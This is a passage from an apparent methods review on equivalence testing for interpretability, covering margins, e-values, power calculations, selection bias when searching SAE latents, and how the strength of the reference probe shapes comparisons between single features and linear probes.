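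A European regulatory advisory committee lets researchers narrow an equivalence margin after seeing the results, but not widen it. Its example is a drug trial with preset limits of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio of two formulations. If the confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15, researchers may conclude that the ratio lies in that narrower range. If it runs from 0.75 to 1.20, they may not widen the limits to include it. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this advice gives researchers a reason to register the widest margin they can and shrink it later. A probe study that preregisters a margin of 0.10 and then claims equivalence within 0.02 has used this strategy, and readers should judge it by how it justified the 0.10.

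### Reporting the smallest margin that would pass

Because any margin can be disputed, some researchers report the smallest margin at which their data would pass an equivalence test, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* does with its exclusion bounds. This bound applies only to the quantity used to calculate it. For example, Ferrara's bound of 0.0015, pooled over eight language models, limits how much better than chance the models reported that their activations had been altered. It does not cover the linear probes that the study also trained on the activations. In two models, these probes detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy on held-out data, so the activations contained information that the models' answers did not convey.

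The bound is so tight partly because the answers rarely changed. If the AUC is an average over pairs, each pair counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and identical answers count as 0.5. If the answers differed in half of the 11,216 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.0033, too large for a bound of 0.0015. For a bound that low, the models must have given the same answer in roughly 99% of pairs. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, never changed its answer, yet its confidence in that answer separated the two kinds of run with an AUC of 0.647. The pooled bound covers only the yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't rule out an effect on confidence a hundred times as large.

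Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that such bounds should replace tests at a fixed margin. They write the smallest passing margin at level α as Δ̂, and it has the guarantee

P(true gap < Δ̂) ≥ 1 − α.

Their main argument is that Δ̂ is more useful for making decisions than a pass or fail at a fixed margin. Suppose that a feature's AUC is 0.01 lower than a probe's, with a standard error of 0.012, and that only a deficit matters. At the 5% level, Δ̂ is 0.01 + 1.645 × 0.012, or 0.030. If each 0.01 of lost AUC means 100 more missed prompts a month, a team that adopts the feature can be 95% confident of missing at most 300 more. Another team, for which lost AUC has different consequences, can do its own calculation from the same Δ̂. With a fixed margin of 0.02, both teams would have learned only that the feature failed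 the test.

The guarantee requires a fixed α. With the same data, Δ̂ is 0.020 at the 20% level and 0.038 at the 1% level. A researcher who picks the most attractive of these values no longer has a valid bound. Koobs and Koning solve this with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An ordinary 5% test can be written as an e-value that equals 20 when the test rejects and 0 otherwise. The test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, so the e-value then averages at most 1.

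For each possible margin Δ, the researcher computes an e-value against the hypothesis that the gap is at least Δ. The bound at level α is the smallest margin whose e-value reaches 1/α. The researcher may choose α after seeing the e-values, provided they never fall as the margin grows. The proof assigns a penalty of 1/α to a wrong bound and 0 to a correct one. If the bound is wrong, the true gap is at least as large as the bound, so the e-value at the true gap is at least 1/α. The penalty therefore never exceeds the e-value at the true gap, whose average is at most 1, so the average penalty is also at most 1, however the researcher picks α. Researchers can choose between a strong claim and a weak one, but a false claim at the 1% level has a penalty of 100, compared with 5 at the 20% level.

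This freedom widens the bounds. The last column below uses a simple e-value, the ratio of the likelihood of the data with no deficit to their likelihood with a deficit of size Δ.

| Level | Bound with the level fixed in advance | Bound with the level chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 0.038 | 0.048 |

E-values also make it easy to combine studies. Suppose two laboratories test the same feature on independent data, and each gets an e-value of 6 against a deficit of 0.03 or more. Neither e-value reaches the 20 needed at the 5% level, but their product, 36, does. When the results share test items, as with several layers of one model, one can average the e-values but not multiply them.

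### Whether a bound establishes equivalence

The usual objection is that a bound always exists, so reporting one is not the same as passing a test. Campbell and Gustafson show that if researchers adjust the margin to fit the data, the test always rejects its null hypothesis. They also describe Ng's argument that such findings are hard to confirm. If a second study of the same size tests the margin that the first only just passed, it will succeed about half the time, because its bound is as likely to be above the first study's as below it.

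The two sides calculate the error rate over different sets of studies. If 100 studies each report the smallest margin they can pass at the 5% level, then on average at most five will report a margin that is too small. Campbell and Gustafson count only those studies. The null hypothesis is true in all of them and the test rejected it every time, so the error rate is 100%. Koobs and Koning count all 100 studies and get an error rate of at most 5%. Both calculations are correct, but Koobs and Koning argue that the second is the one that helps people make decisions.

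Koobs and Koning are right that the bound is a sound statistical statement. But it doesn't settle whether two readouts match, because a study with a tiny test set can report a valid bound of 0.30. Someone has to decide whether a difference of that size matters, and a paper that claims a single feature "performs as well as" a probe has made that decision for its readers. Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed margin is appropriate when the outcome depends entirely on which side of the margin the gap falls. A published claim of equivalence is close to that situation.

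Researchers who fixed a margin in advance can report whether the test showed equivalence and add the confidence bound on the difference for readers who prefer another margin. Those who didn't can still report the bound, for example that the feature trails the probe by less than 0.03 with 95% confidence. This is accurate without claiming equivalence, and a reader who needs the gap to be under 0.02 can see that the study hasn't shown it.

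## How small can a study be before the test becomes useless or misleading?

Two readouts with the same true AUC will always fail an equivalence test if the study is small enough. The test's power is the probability that they pass when the true gap between their AUCs has a stated value inside the margin. Researchers can calculate power before collecting data, and it is close to zero for many studies of ordinary size.

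### When TOST cannot pass

TOST at the 5% level establishes equivalence when the 90% interval lies inside the margins. The estimated gap d therefore has to satisfy

−m + 1.645 × SE < d < m − 1.645 × SE.

With a margin of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.01, the estimate must fall between about −0.014 and +0.014. A larger standard error narrows this window from both sides, and the window closes completely when

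m ≤ 1.645 × SE.

From that point on, no estimate can pass, including an estimate of exactly zero.

While the window is open, the power is the probability that the estimate lands in it. Knopov and Shvai treat the standard error as known and the estimate as normally distributed around the true gap Δ, which gives

Power = Φ((m − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((m + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and a negative result means the power is zero. In the most favourable case, where the true gap is zero, the two Φ terms are equal, so 80% power requires each to be 0.9. Since Φ(1.28) = 0.9, the margin must be at least 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors. The standard error can therefore be at most about a third of the margin.

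### How many texts a margin requires

In the earlier example, a single feature and a linear probe both had an AUC of 0.90 on 50 positive and 50 negative texts, and the standard error of the gap was 0.020. With that standard error, the test can establish equivalence only for margins above 1.645 × 0.020 = 0.033, even when the observed gap is zero, so this study could not have done so for a margin of 0.03.

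For 80% power when the true gap is zero, the standard error must fall to 0.03/2.93, or about 0.010. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of texts, so halving the standard error takes four times as many texts, or about 200 per class. If the true gap is 0.01, the study needs about 320 per class because the estimates centre nearer the edge of the window. The table shows the chance of passing with a margin of 0.03.

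| Texts per class | SE | True gap 0 | True gap 0.01 | True gap 0.02 | True gap 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 35% | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| 200 | 0.010 | 81% | 62% | 26% | 5% |
| 320 | 0.008 | 97% | 80% | 35% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 72% | 5% |

These numbers hold if the texts are independent, both readouts are finished and have an AUC near 0.90, and their AUC estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation matters most and is the hardest to guess. For 80% power when the true gap is zero, the study would need about 500 texts per class at a correlation of 0.5, but only about 50 at 0.95.

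Grolleau and colleagues criticise the habit of choosing sample sizes by rules of thumb, such as 100 cases and 100 non-cases for an AUC. In the example above, that rule gives a one in three chance of success at best. Their software instead takes a small pilot set scored by both models, draws many samples of the planned size from it, and counts how often a DeLong test finds a significant difference. For equivalence, one would count how often the 90% interval lies inside the margins. This treats the pilot's observed gap as the true gap, so a pilot that happens to show a gap near the margin will give the planned study a very low estimated chance of success.

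Narrowing the margin is expensive, because the required number of texts grows with 1/m².

| Margin | Texts per class if the true gap is 0 | Texts per class if the true gap is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.03 | 200 | 320 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 1,260 |
| 0.01 | 1,750 | no number is enough |

In the last entry, the true gap equals the margin, so the chance of passing stays at or below 5% however many texts there are.

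For accuracy, the requirement depends on how often the two readouts disagree about which items they get right. With a disagreement rate q and a true gap of zero, the number of items for 80% power is

n = 2.93² × q / m².

Comparing a feature and a probe that disagree on 10% of texts requires about 950 texts for a margin of 0.03. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses a similar formula to compare compressed language models with their originals. MMLU, a broad exam, needs nearly three times as many questions as GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, because the typical disagreement rate is 14% on MMLU and 5% on GPQA. However, the paper uses 2.49 in place of 2.93. By the power formula above, this gives 60% power when the true gap is zero, not the 80% stated in the paper. Its requirement of 2,164 MMLU questions for a margin of two points should be about 3,000.

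### How many training runs a margin requires

A claim about two methods needs enough training runs as well as enough items. Knopov and Shvai derive the number of independent runs per method for 80% power when the true gap is zero:

n ≥ 2 × (σ² + v) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

Here σ² is the between-run variance and v is the item-level variance from the two-level model. If every run uses the same test set and the claim is limited to that set, the observed variance of the run scores replaces σ² + v.

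The image-model comparison used a margin of 0.01, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.0080. The formula gives 10.9, so each method needs at least eleven runs, or twelve with t cut-offs. For other margins, the required number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

| Margin | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 45 |
| 0.0075 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 12 |
| 0.015 | 6 |
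| 0.02 | 5 |

These counts also assume that the methods perform identically. If the true gap equaled the observed 0.0056, twelve runs would give 36% power, and 80% power would require about 42 runs.

With the study's two runs per method, the t cut-off is 2.92. At a standard error of 0.008, the margin would have to exceed 2.92 × 0.008 = 0.023 for any observed difference to pass the test. The chance of passing is still about 3% instead of zero because the standard error is an estimate and sometimes comes out far too low.

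The same thing happens with real training runs. Knopov and Shvai compared two optimisers, and separately two activation functions, using ten matched pairs of small image networks for each comparison. With all ten pairs, both comparisons showed equivalence within 0.01 of accuracy. When they reanalysed every possible subset of two pairs, only 2% to 4% showed equivalence. With five pairs, 7% to 9% did. A researcher who stopped at five pairs would almost certainly have called these comparisons inconclusive.

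On some tasks, testing for equivalence within a narrow margin takes more runs than any study could realistically do. On the sentence-pair dataset where BERT training was unstable, a margin of one accuracy point would require 636 runs per method, and even a margin of five points would require 27.

A linear probe takes much less compute to refit than BERT. If a researcher refits the probe and reselects the feature on a new training sample in each run, the formula uses the standard deviation of the per-run gaps, without the factor of 2. With a standard deviation of 0.01 and a margin of 0.01, the study needs nine runs, or eleven with t cut-offs.

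The run-count formula is unreliable below five runs. In simulations with two runs per method, it predicted almost no chance of passing in cases where the actual rate reached 18%. With three, its predictions ranged from 17 percentage points too low to 5 too high. Knopov and Shvai advise using five runs whenever the formula gives a smaller number.

A more serious problem is that the formula needs a variance, and small pilots estimate variances badly. The requirement of twelve runs was calculated from a pilot with only two runs per method. Assuming normal scores with the same spread in both methods, the 95% interval for the true variance implies that the required number could be anywhere from four runs to about 430.

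Knopov and Shvai tested a more careful plan on 1,000 networks trained identically except for their seeds. They took a pilot of five runs per method, used its variance to calculate how many runs the test needed, and then did the test on fresh runs. The target was 80% power, but the actual power was 66% with one margin and 60% with a narrower one. An estimated variance is more often below the true value than above it, so most pilots led to too few runs. A minority of the networks were also unusually bad, and there is a 60% chance that ten pilot runs include none of the worst 5%.

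Their remedy is to use the upper 80% confidence bound for the variance instead of the estimate. With a pilot of five runs per method, the bound is about 1.7 times the estimate. Using it raised the power to 80% and 78%, but required about one and a half times as many runs in total.

### What a wider margin or a looser level costs

Researchers who cannot collect more data can raise the power by widening the margin or raising the significance level above 5%. Both changes also make the test more likely to count readouts as equivalent when they really differ. The first four rows below use the study with 50 texts per class.

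| Texts per class | Margin | Level | Passes if the true gap is 0 | Passes if the true gap is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.03 | 20% | 47% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% | 59% | 24% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 5% | 81% | 43% |
| 200 | 0.03 | 5% | 81% | 5% |

With a margin of 0.06, the small study has the same 81% power as the larger one, but it is more than eight times as likely to pass a feature that trails by 0.03.

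A stricter confidence level lowers a test's power, as a company's evaluation of its own detector of AI-generated speech shows. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) required the 99% interval for a difference in accuracy to lie within two percentage points of zero. As a check, they split four sets of recordings at random into halves of 1,280. Such halves differ only by chance, yet two of the four sets failed. At an accuracy of 97%, roughly that of the sets that failed, this design has a power of only about 30%. The usual 90% interval would have raised it to 81%. Müller and colleagues take the failures as a sign that their margin is demanding, but the 99% level also contributes to the low power.

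### How small studies produce false equivalence

A correctly calculated TOST keeps the rate of false equivalence at or near 5% however small the study is. But when power is low, the few studies that pass are weak evidence of a match. With two runs per method and the variance from the image-model case, passing requires an unusually small estimate of the standard error. For a version of the test that assumes equal variances, Knopov and Shvai calculate a 5.4% chance of passing if the true gap is zero. The same calculation gives 2.8% if the true gap equals the margin, so a pass is only about twice as likely when the gap is zero. With twelve runs, the chances are about 81% and 5%, which makes a pass about sixteen times as likely when the gap is zero.

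In a very small sample, the standard error can be exactly zero. In one of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons on film reviews, the two gaps were identical in 18 of the 300 possible subsets of two pairs. Knopov and Shvai counted these subsets as failures to establish equivalence, which is the safe choice.

Using the normal cut-off of 1.645 with only a few runs raises the error rate. The table assumes equal variances and a true gap equal to the margin.

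| Runs per method | Correct cut-off | False equivalence with a cut-off of 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | up to 12% |
| 3 | 2.13 | up to 9% |
| 5 | 1.86 | up to 7% |
| 12 | 1.72 | up to 6% |

Even with the correct cut-off, the test can't detect failures too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose one training run in ten collapses and loses 0.30 of AUC, while the rest match the reference. The method's true average is then 0.03 worse, but five runs include no collapse 59% of the time. In those studies, the scores look consistent and close to the reference, and the method will usually pass a test with a margin of 0.03. Knopov and Shvai recommend inspecting individual runs for such failures, although a few runs without failures can't rule them out.

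Testing many layers or features and reporting only the passes is probably the easiest mistake to make in interpretability, where one set of activations can supply dozens of comparisons. Low power makes this selective reporting worse because it reduces correct passes much more sharply than false ones. Suppose a researcher compares a feature with a probe at 20 layers, using a margin of 0.03, and the two truly match at four layers and differ by 0.03 at the other sixteen. With 100 texts per class, the researcher can expect 4 × 35% = 1.4 correct passes and 16 × 4.5% = 0.7 false ones, so a third of the reported matches would be wrong. With 320 texts per class, the expected numbers are 3.9 and 0.8, and the share of wrong matches falls to about a sixth.

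The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With ten layers, each test runs at the 0.5% level, and the cut-off rises from 1.645 to 2.58. The study with 200 texts per class would need about 340 per class to keep 80% power at each layer. Knopov and Shvai point out that testing one comparison against several margins needs no correction, because a pair that passes at a margin of 0.01 always passes at 0.02. They also note that averaging over several test sets leaves only one test, but the claim is then about the average.

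### An equivalence claim based on three runs

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines why language models fail at puzzles that take many exact steps. If they fail because they prefer to reason briefly, encouraging them to reason for longer should help. This encouragement raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points across twelve models. The paper reports that none of these gains was significant and that TOST was consistent with equivalence within five points.

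Each test used three runs per condition. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.1% (p = 0.38). If the p-value comes from a paired t-test, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the 90% interval runs from −1.3 to +2.9, well inside the margin.

But the three runs repeated the same puzzles with the same model, so they were not independent samples of anything the claim is about. Guo and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next token every time, so the runs differed only through small irregularities in the computing hardware and servers. The interval shows how repeatable the result is, not how it would change with other puzzles. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their equivalence claim "suggestive".

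A better test would have compared the two conditions puzzle by puzzle, but Guo and colleagues couldn't run it because they hadn't kept results that linked each puzzle across conditions. An unpaired comparison was still possible and would probably have supported the same conclusion. The reported accuracies come from the harder puzzles in a set of 5,000. Even if only 1,000 puzzles were that hard, the unpaired 90% interval for GPT-4o would run from about −2.5 to +4.1 points, assuming the puzzles are independent. So the claim may well be right, but the three runs don't support it.

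The paper also corrected its significance tests for the large number of comparisons. This made differences harder to find, so the results stayed non-significant. A claim of equivalence requires correcting the TOST p-values, which makes equivalence harder to establish.

### A study that declined to test equivalence

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight language models questions from the American law school admission test, phrasing the request in three ways. Ku judged the 77 questions in the newest official exam too few for an equivalence test with a margin of two percentage points, and reported only significance tests for that exam. For the equivalence tests, Ku used 1,037 questions from ten older exams.

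The decision was correct. With 77 questions, two conditions can pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 only if they disagree on less than 1.2% of questions, which is less than one question. They would have to agree on every question, and even then they would pass only because the simple standard error would be zero. Tango's score interval, which remains valid in that case, extends 3.4 percentage points to either side of zero, beyond the 2-point margin.

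On the larger set, the number of equivalence tests a model passed was only weakly related to how much its accuracy changed. The p-values below come from a test of whether accuracy was the same under all three phrasings.

| Model | Accuracy under the three phrasings | p | Equivalence tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8%, 98.6%, 98.6% | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2%, 93.3%, 93.2% | 0.97 | 4 of 9 |
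| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7%, 57.9%, 56.6% | 0.67 | 0 of 9 |

QwQ-32B had the most stable accuracy of the three models but still failed most of its tests. Ku attributes the small models' failures to higher variability at lower accuracy. With 1,037 questions, two phrasings can't pass an equivalence test with a margin of two percentage points if their results differ on more than about 15% of questions, even when their accuracies are identical. A model with 57% accuracy can easily exceed that rate. A weak probe and a weak feature will have the same problem, so a test set large enough for strong readouts may be useless for weak ones.

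### Reporting an inconclusive result

When a test is inconclusive, researchers should report enough for readers to tell whether there was too little data or the gap was too close to the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* proposes a reporting standard with five parts: the margin, a paired test at that margin, the disagreement rate alongside the difference in accuracy, the number of items used alongside the number required, and the results for every item. It also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had a margin stated in advance.

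The paper applies the standard to two methods of compressing a model. Their accuracies on 1,000 maths problems differed by only 0.58 points, but the methods disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. The 95% interval ran from −2.24 to +1.34, and by the paper's formula, a margin of two points required 2,730 problems. The paper concludes that the evaluation couldn't support a claim of equivalence, and stresses that this is not evidence that the methods differ.

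For the feature and the probe with 50 texts per class, the report could read:

> The feature and the probe both had an AUC of 0.90 (difference 0.000, 90% interval −0.033 to +0.033). We did not establish equivalence within 0.03, and a study of this size could not have done so. Reaching 80% power would require about 200 texts per class, assuming the true difference is zero and the correlation between the readouts stays the same.

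Studies should report power at a true gap of zero, or at another gap chosen for its meaning, rather than at the observed gap. Power at the observed gap is largely determined by the p-value, so it will look low after almost any inconclusive result. Power at a true gap of zero depends mainly on the design. If that power was near zero, the study provides little evidence about whether the readouts match. If it was 95% and the test still failed to show equivalence, the true gap is probably not zero, although it may still lie inside the margin.

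An inconclusive study can serve as a pilot for a larger one by supplying the variance and correlation used in the sample-size formulas. Knopov and Shvai advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test, because reusing them makes the study's size depend on its own results. The same advice applies to texts, because a researcher who keeps adding a few and retesting until the confidence interval fits within the equivalence bounds has many chances to pass by luck.

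## What changes when the feature or the reference probe was chosen by search?

An equivalence test keeps the rate of false equivalence to 5% only if researchers fix both readouts before scoring them on the test texts. They usually find a single feature by trying thousands of latents and keeping the best, and they often choose the layer the same way. If they search and test on the same texts, the best latent's score is partly luck. They also need to search for a good reference probe, because a feature can easily match an untuned probe.

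### The best of many useless features

A useless feature has a true AUC of 0.5, but its AUC on a small test set will differ from that by chance. With n₁ positives, n₀ negatives and no ties, the standard deviation is

SD = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)]

With 50 positive and 50 negative texts, a useless feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.058. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 useless features scores about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.058 = 0.69. If the researcher also accepts features that are more active on the negatives and reverses their sign, there are in effect 2,000 candidates, and the best scores about 0.70.

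| Useless features searched | 50 texts per class | 200 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 131,072 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Luck usually contributes less than this with a real SAE, because many latents are correlated and a latent that is active on only a few texts can't score far from 0.5 by chance.

In an equivalence test, the greater risk comes from features that perform well but still fall short of equivalence. Suppose 20 latents all trail a probe by exactly the equivalence margin of 0.03, and each estimated gap has an independent error with a standard error of 0.010. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to trail by only 0.011. A researcher who picks that latent and runs TOST on the same texts will wrongly declare equivalence 64% of the time. The paper would report a single test, so readers would see no reason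 to correct for multiple comparisons.

Searching over layers has the same effect on a smaller scale. For each model, Carmichael chose the layer with the highest average validation score from a handful of candidates. On a separate test split, nine of 12 models scored lower than on the validation data. The average difference was 4.3% of the score. The largest was a drop from 0.275 to 0.236, which Carmichael attributes to the test run using fewer training seeds. The bias from choosing the layer this way was probably small because the scores of each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015.

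### Keeping the search away from the test

The remedy is to use different texts for the search and the test:

1. Divide the texts into a search set and a test set, keeping paraphrases of one question on the same side.
2. On the search set, choose the feature, its sign, the layer, the SAE and the token positions. If the measure is accuracy, choose the threshold there as well.
3. Train and tune the reference on the search set, and let it have its own choice of layer.
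4. Record both readouts, then score them on the test set once.
5. Run the equivalence test on those scores.

From the fourth step on, both readouts are fixed, so the DeLong method applies as usual. If the search set is small, the search may pick a mediocre latent, and that latent's lower test score fairly reflects what one can find with so few texts.

The latent that a search selects can also change when the search is repeated. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences to complete with the right name, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and it failed on 61. Out of 24,576 latents, they picked the one whose average activation differed most between failures and successes, relative to its spread. It predicted failure with an AUC of 0.839. When they repeated the search on four new sets of prompts,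 a different latent came first every time. The original top ten had nearly equal effect sizes, so small changes in the prompts could reorder them.

A researcher who has too few texts for separate search and test sets can use cross-validation, but must repeat the entire search within each training fold. Different folds may choose different latents, so the result applies to the search procedure, not to any particular latent. Ranking the features on all the data before cross-validating doesn't remove the selection bias, because the labels of the test folds influence the ranking.

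Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have used this order when they fitted a regression to their top 100 latents. Even if all 24,576 latents were independent, normally distributed noise, this bias would be large enough that adding up the 100 that best separated the 61 failures from the 239 successes would give a cross-validated AUC above 0.99. Their actual result doesn't seem to depend on the ranking, since a regression on all 24,576 latents, which needed no ranking, scored 0.933, compared with 0.927 for the top 100.

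To support a claim about the search, each bootstrap round has to draw a new training sample, repeat the search on it, and score the selected feature or probe on texts outside that sample.

If the search and the test used the same texts, the null distribution also has to include the search. To build it, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, searches all the latents again and records the winner's score. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and 50 texts per class, the correct null is centred near 0.69, whereas shuffling the labels for the winning latent alone gives a null centred on 0.5.

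### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues built these precautions into their comparison on 113 tasks. They used activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they ranked an SAE's latents by how much the average activation differed between positive and negative training texts, then fitted a logistic regression to the top 16 or 128.

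The researchers compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each ordinary method had ten settings to choose from. The researchers selected the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added, so the difference in test AUC measures the gain from having SAE probes as an option.

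They expected SAE probes to help most when an ordinary probe is hard to train, so they tested four difficult conditions as well as the standard one.

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training texts | Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No meaningful improvement |
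| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

For label noise and shifted data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. Wrong labels in a search set make it unreliable for choosing the better method.

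The average improvement from adding SAE probes can be near zero even if they don't match ordinary probes. When the validation scores favour an ordinary method, that method is selected with or without SAE probes, so the difference in test AUC is exactly zero. This happened on 99 of the 113 tasks in the standard condition. In the direct comparisons, which are more informative, SAE probes had a lower average AUC than logistic regression in every condition. A separate count found that they beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of tasks, but a count of wins can't distinguish a usual shortfall of 0.001 from one of 0.1.

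A single latent usually did worse still. On almost all the tasks, AUC rose as the number of latents increased from 1 to 512. Some individual latents did well, though. One identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, and another identified headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUC of 0.782, although its description was "strings of numbers". The researchers found these by trying each task's top 128 latents. The best of 128 useless features would score about 0.53 on a balanced test set of the average size (1,945 texts), so luck explains little of either result.

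In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh recall that an early version of the project used the kind of search described above. They compared the highest test AUC from each side, and SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose the method by validation AUC instead, they could no longer pick the winner reliably, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance.

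Even the final study has a small test-set leak, because Kantamneni and colleagues used test AUCs to choose the SAEs and the number of latents to keep. They relied on trends over many datasets, and any bias would have favoured the SAE probes, so it can't explain the negative result.

The choice of layer may have worked against the SAE probes, because all tasks used layer 20, where the ordinary methods did best on average. Commenters on Subhash and Josh's post point out that an ordinary probe can combine many weak signals at a poor layer, while an SAE probe with only a few latents needs those latents to represent the concept at that layer. Someone who replied doubted that this made a big difference but accepted that it favoured the ordinary probes. The effect would be largest for a probe that uses a single latent, and choosing the layer separately for each method on the search set would remove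 it.

### One latent against a full probe

The latent that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found had an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.929 for a regression on GPT-2's 768 raw activations. They say their top 100 latents, with an AUC of 0.927, match the raw activations, but they ran no equivalence test. With 61 failures and 239 successes, the AUCs of 0.927 and 0.929 each have a standard error of about 0.023. If the two had a correlation of 0.8, the 90% interval for their difference would be about −0.026 to +0.022. The top 100 latents would then count as equivalent to the raw activations with a margin of 0.03 but not with 0.02, ignoring uncertainty from refitting and from ranking the latents.

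A probe on a single latent is also less accurate than a probe on a small group of latents from the same SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard set of SAE benchmarks five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The table shows the average accuracy of probes on one latent and on five, and the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level for one-latent probes.

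| Benchmark | One latent | Five latents | Smallest reliable difference (one latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.035 |
| Version based on Kantamneni and colleagues, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.004 |

On the five-dataset version, two runs of the same SAE can differ by more than a margin of 0.03, so any comparison of single latents on that benchmark would need to average over several seeds.

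None of these comparisons tests one latent against a full probe with a margin fixed in advance. They suggest that a single latent usually performs worse than a full probe, with exceptions on some tasks. To show that a latent matches the probe on one of those tasks, a researcher would have to choose the latent on one set of texts and run the equivalence test on another.

### Random dictionaries

Even a properly tested match may have little to do with the SAE's training. An SAE has tens of thousands of directions in activation space, and one of them might fit a concept by chance. Running the same search on the same texts with a random dictionary, which is an SAE-like list of untrained directions, shows how much of the match comes from having so many directions to choose from.

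A random dictionary does badly in a simple case where both classes are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction and the best possible linear probe has an AUC of 0.99. With 768-dimensional activations, the best of 24,576 random directions has a correlation of only about 0.15 with the probe's direction. Its AUC would be about 0.64, even with unlimited texts. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction could do better if the concept lies along one with large variation, so the baseline has to be measured on the activations themselves.

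Chanin's audit includes several broken SAEs as controls. One has random weights, another has random weights and a realistic number of active latents, and a third has a shuffled decoder (the part that converts latents back into activations). Only the first two would be useful in a probe study. A probe reads the latents before they reach the decoder, so shuffling the decoder wouldn't change the AUC.

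In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes which SAE latents are active together. They could still detect the change with a random dictionary in place of the trained SAE, so their finding doesn't depend on what the SAE had learned. The same result would undermine a claim that an SAE latent has captured a concept.

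### How the strength of the reference decides the result

A weak reference is easy to match or beat. Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAE probes that used each latent's highest value across all tokens in a prompt. The SAE probes' share of wins against ordinary probes that used only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most. When both sides could choose between the last token and all tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so their earlier gain came partly from using more of the text.

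A reference probe can also be weak because it had too little training data, even if its scores are consistent across seeds. Carmichael trained linear probes on a model with 896 activations per token. With 150 training tokens per activation, the probe scored about 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 over seven seeds. The score rose to 0.215 with 600 tokens per activation and 0.248 with 1,000. A feature that scored 0.15 would have matched the first probe but scored about 0.10 below the last.

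These scores are partial rank correlations, which Carmichael also used to compare linear and nonlinear probes. The probes predict whether the language model's loss on a token is higher than expected from the model's confidence and the size of its activations. The partial rank correlation measures how well a probe's scores order the tokens by loss after controlling for those two quantities. For GPT-2, the ordinary rank correlation was 0.514 and the partial one was 0.289.

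In the matched comparison, the two-layer network had the same training settings as the linear probe. TOST on the gaps in ten models found the two equivalent within 0.03. Carmichael set this margin at twice the variation in scores among the best layers, which was 0.015, and reports the equivalence result without the average gap or its interval.

In the tuned comparison, Carmichael tried 12 combinations of network width, learning rate and training length, and chose one using the validation data. The scores below come from separate test data.

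| Model | Linear probe | Tuned network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.293 | 0.339 | 0.046 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.219 | 0.254 | 0.035 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.277 | 0.325 | 0.048 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.038 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.051 |
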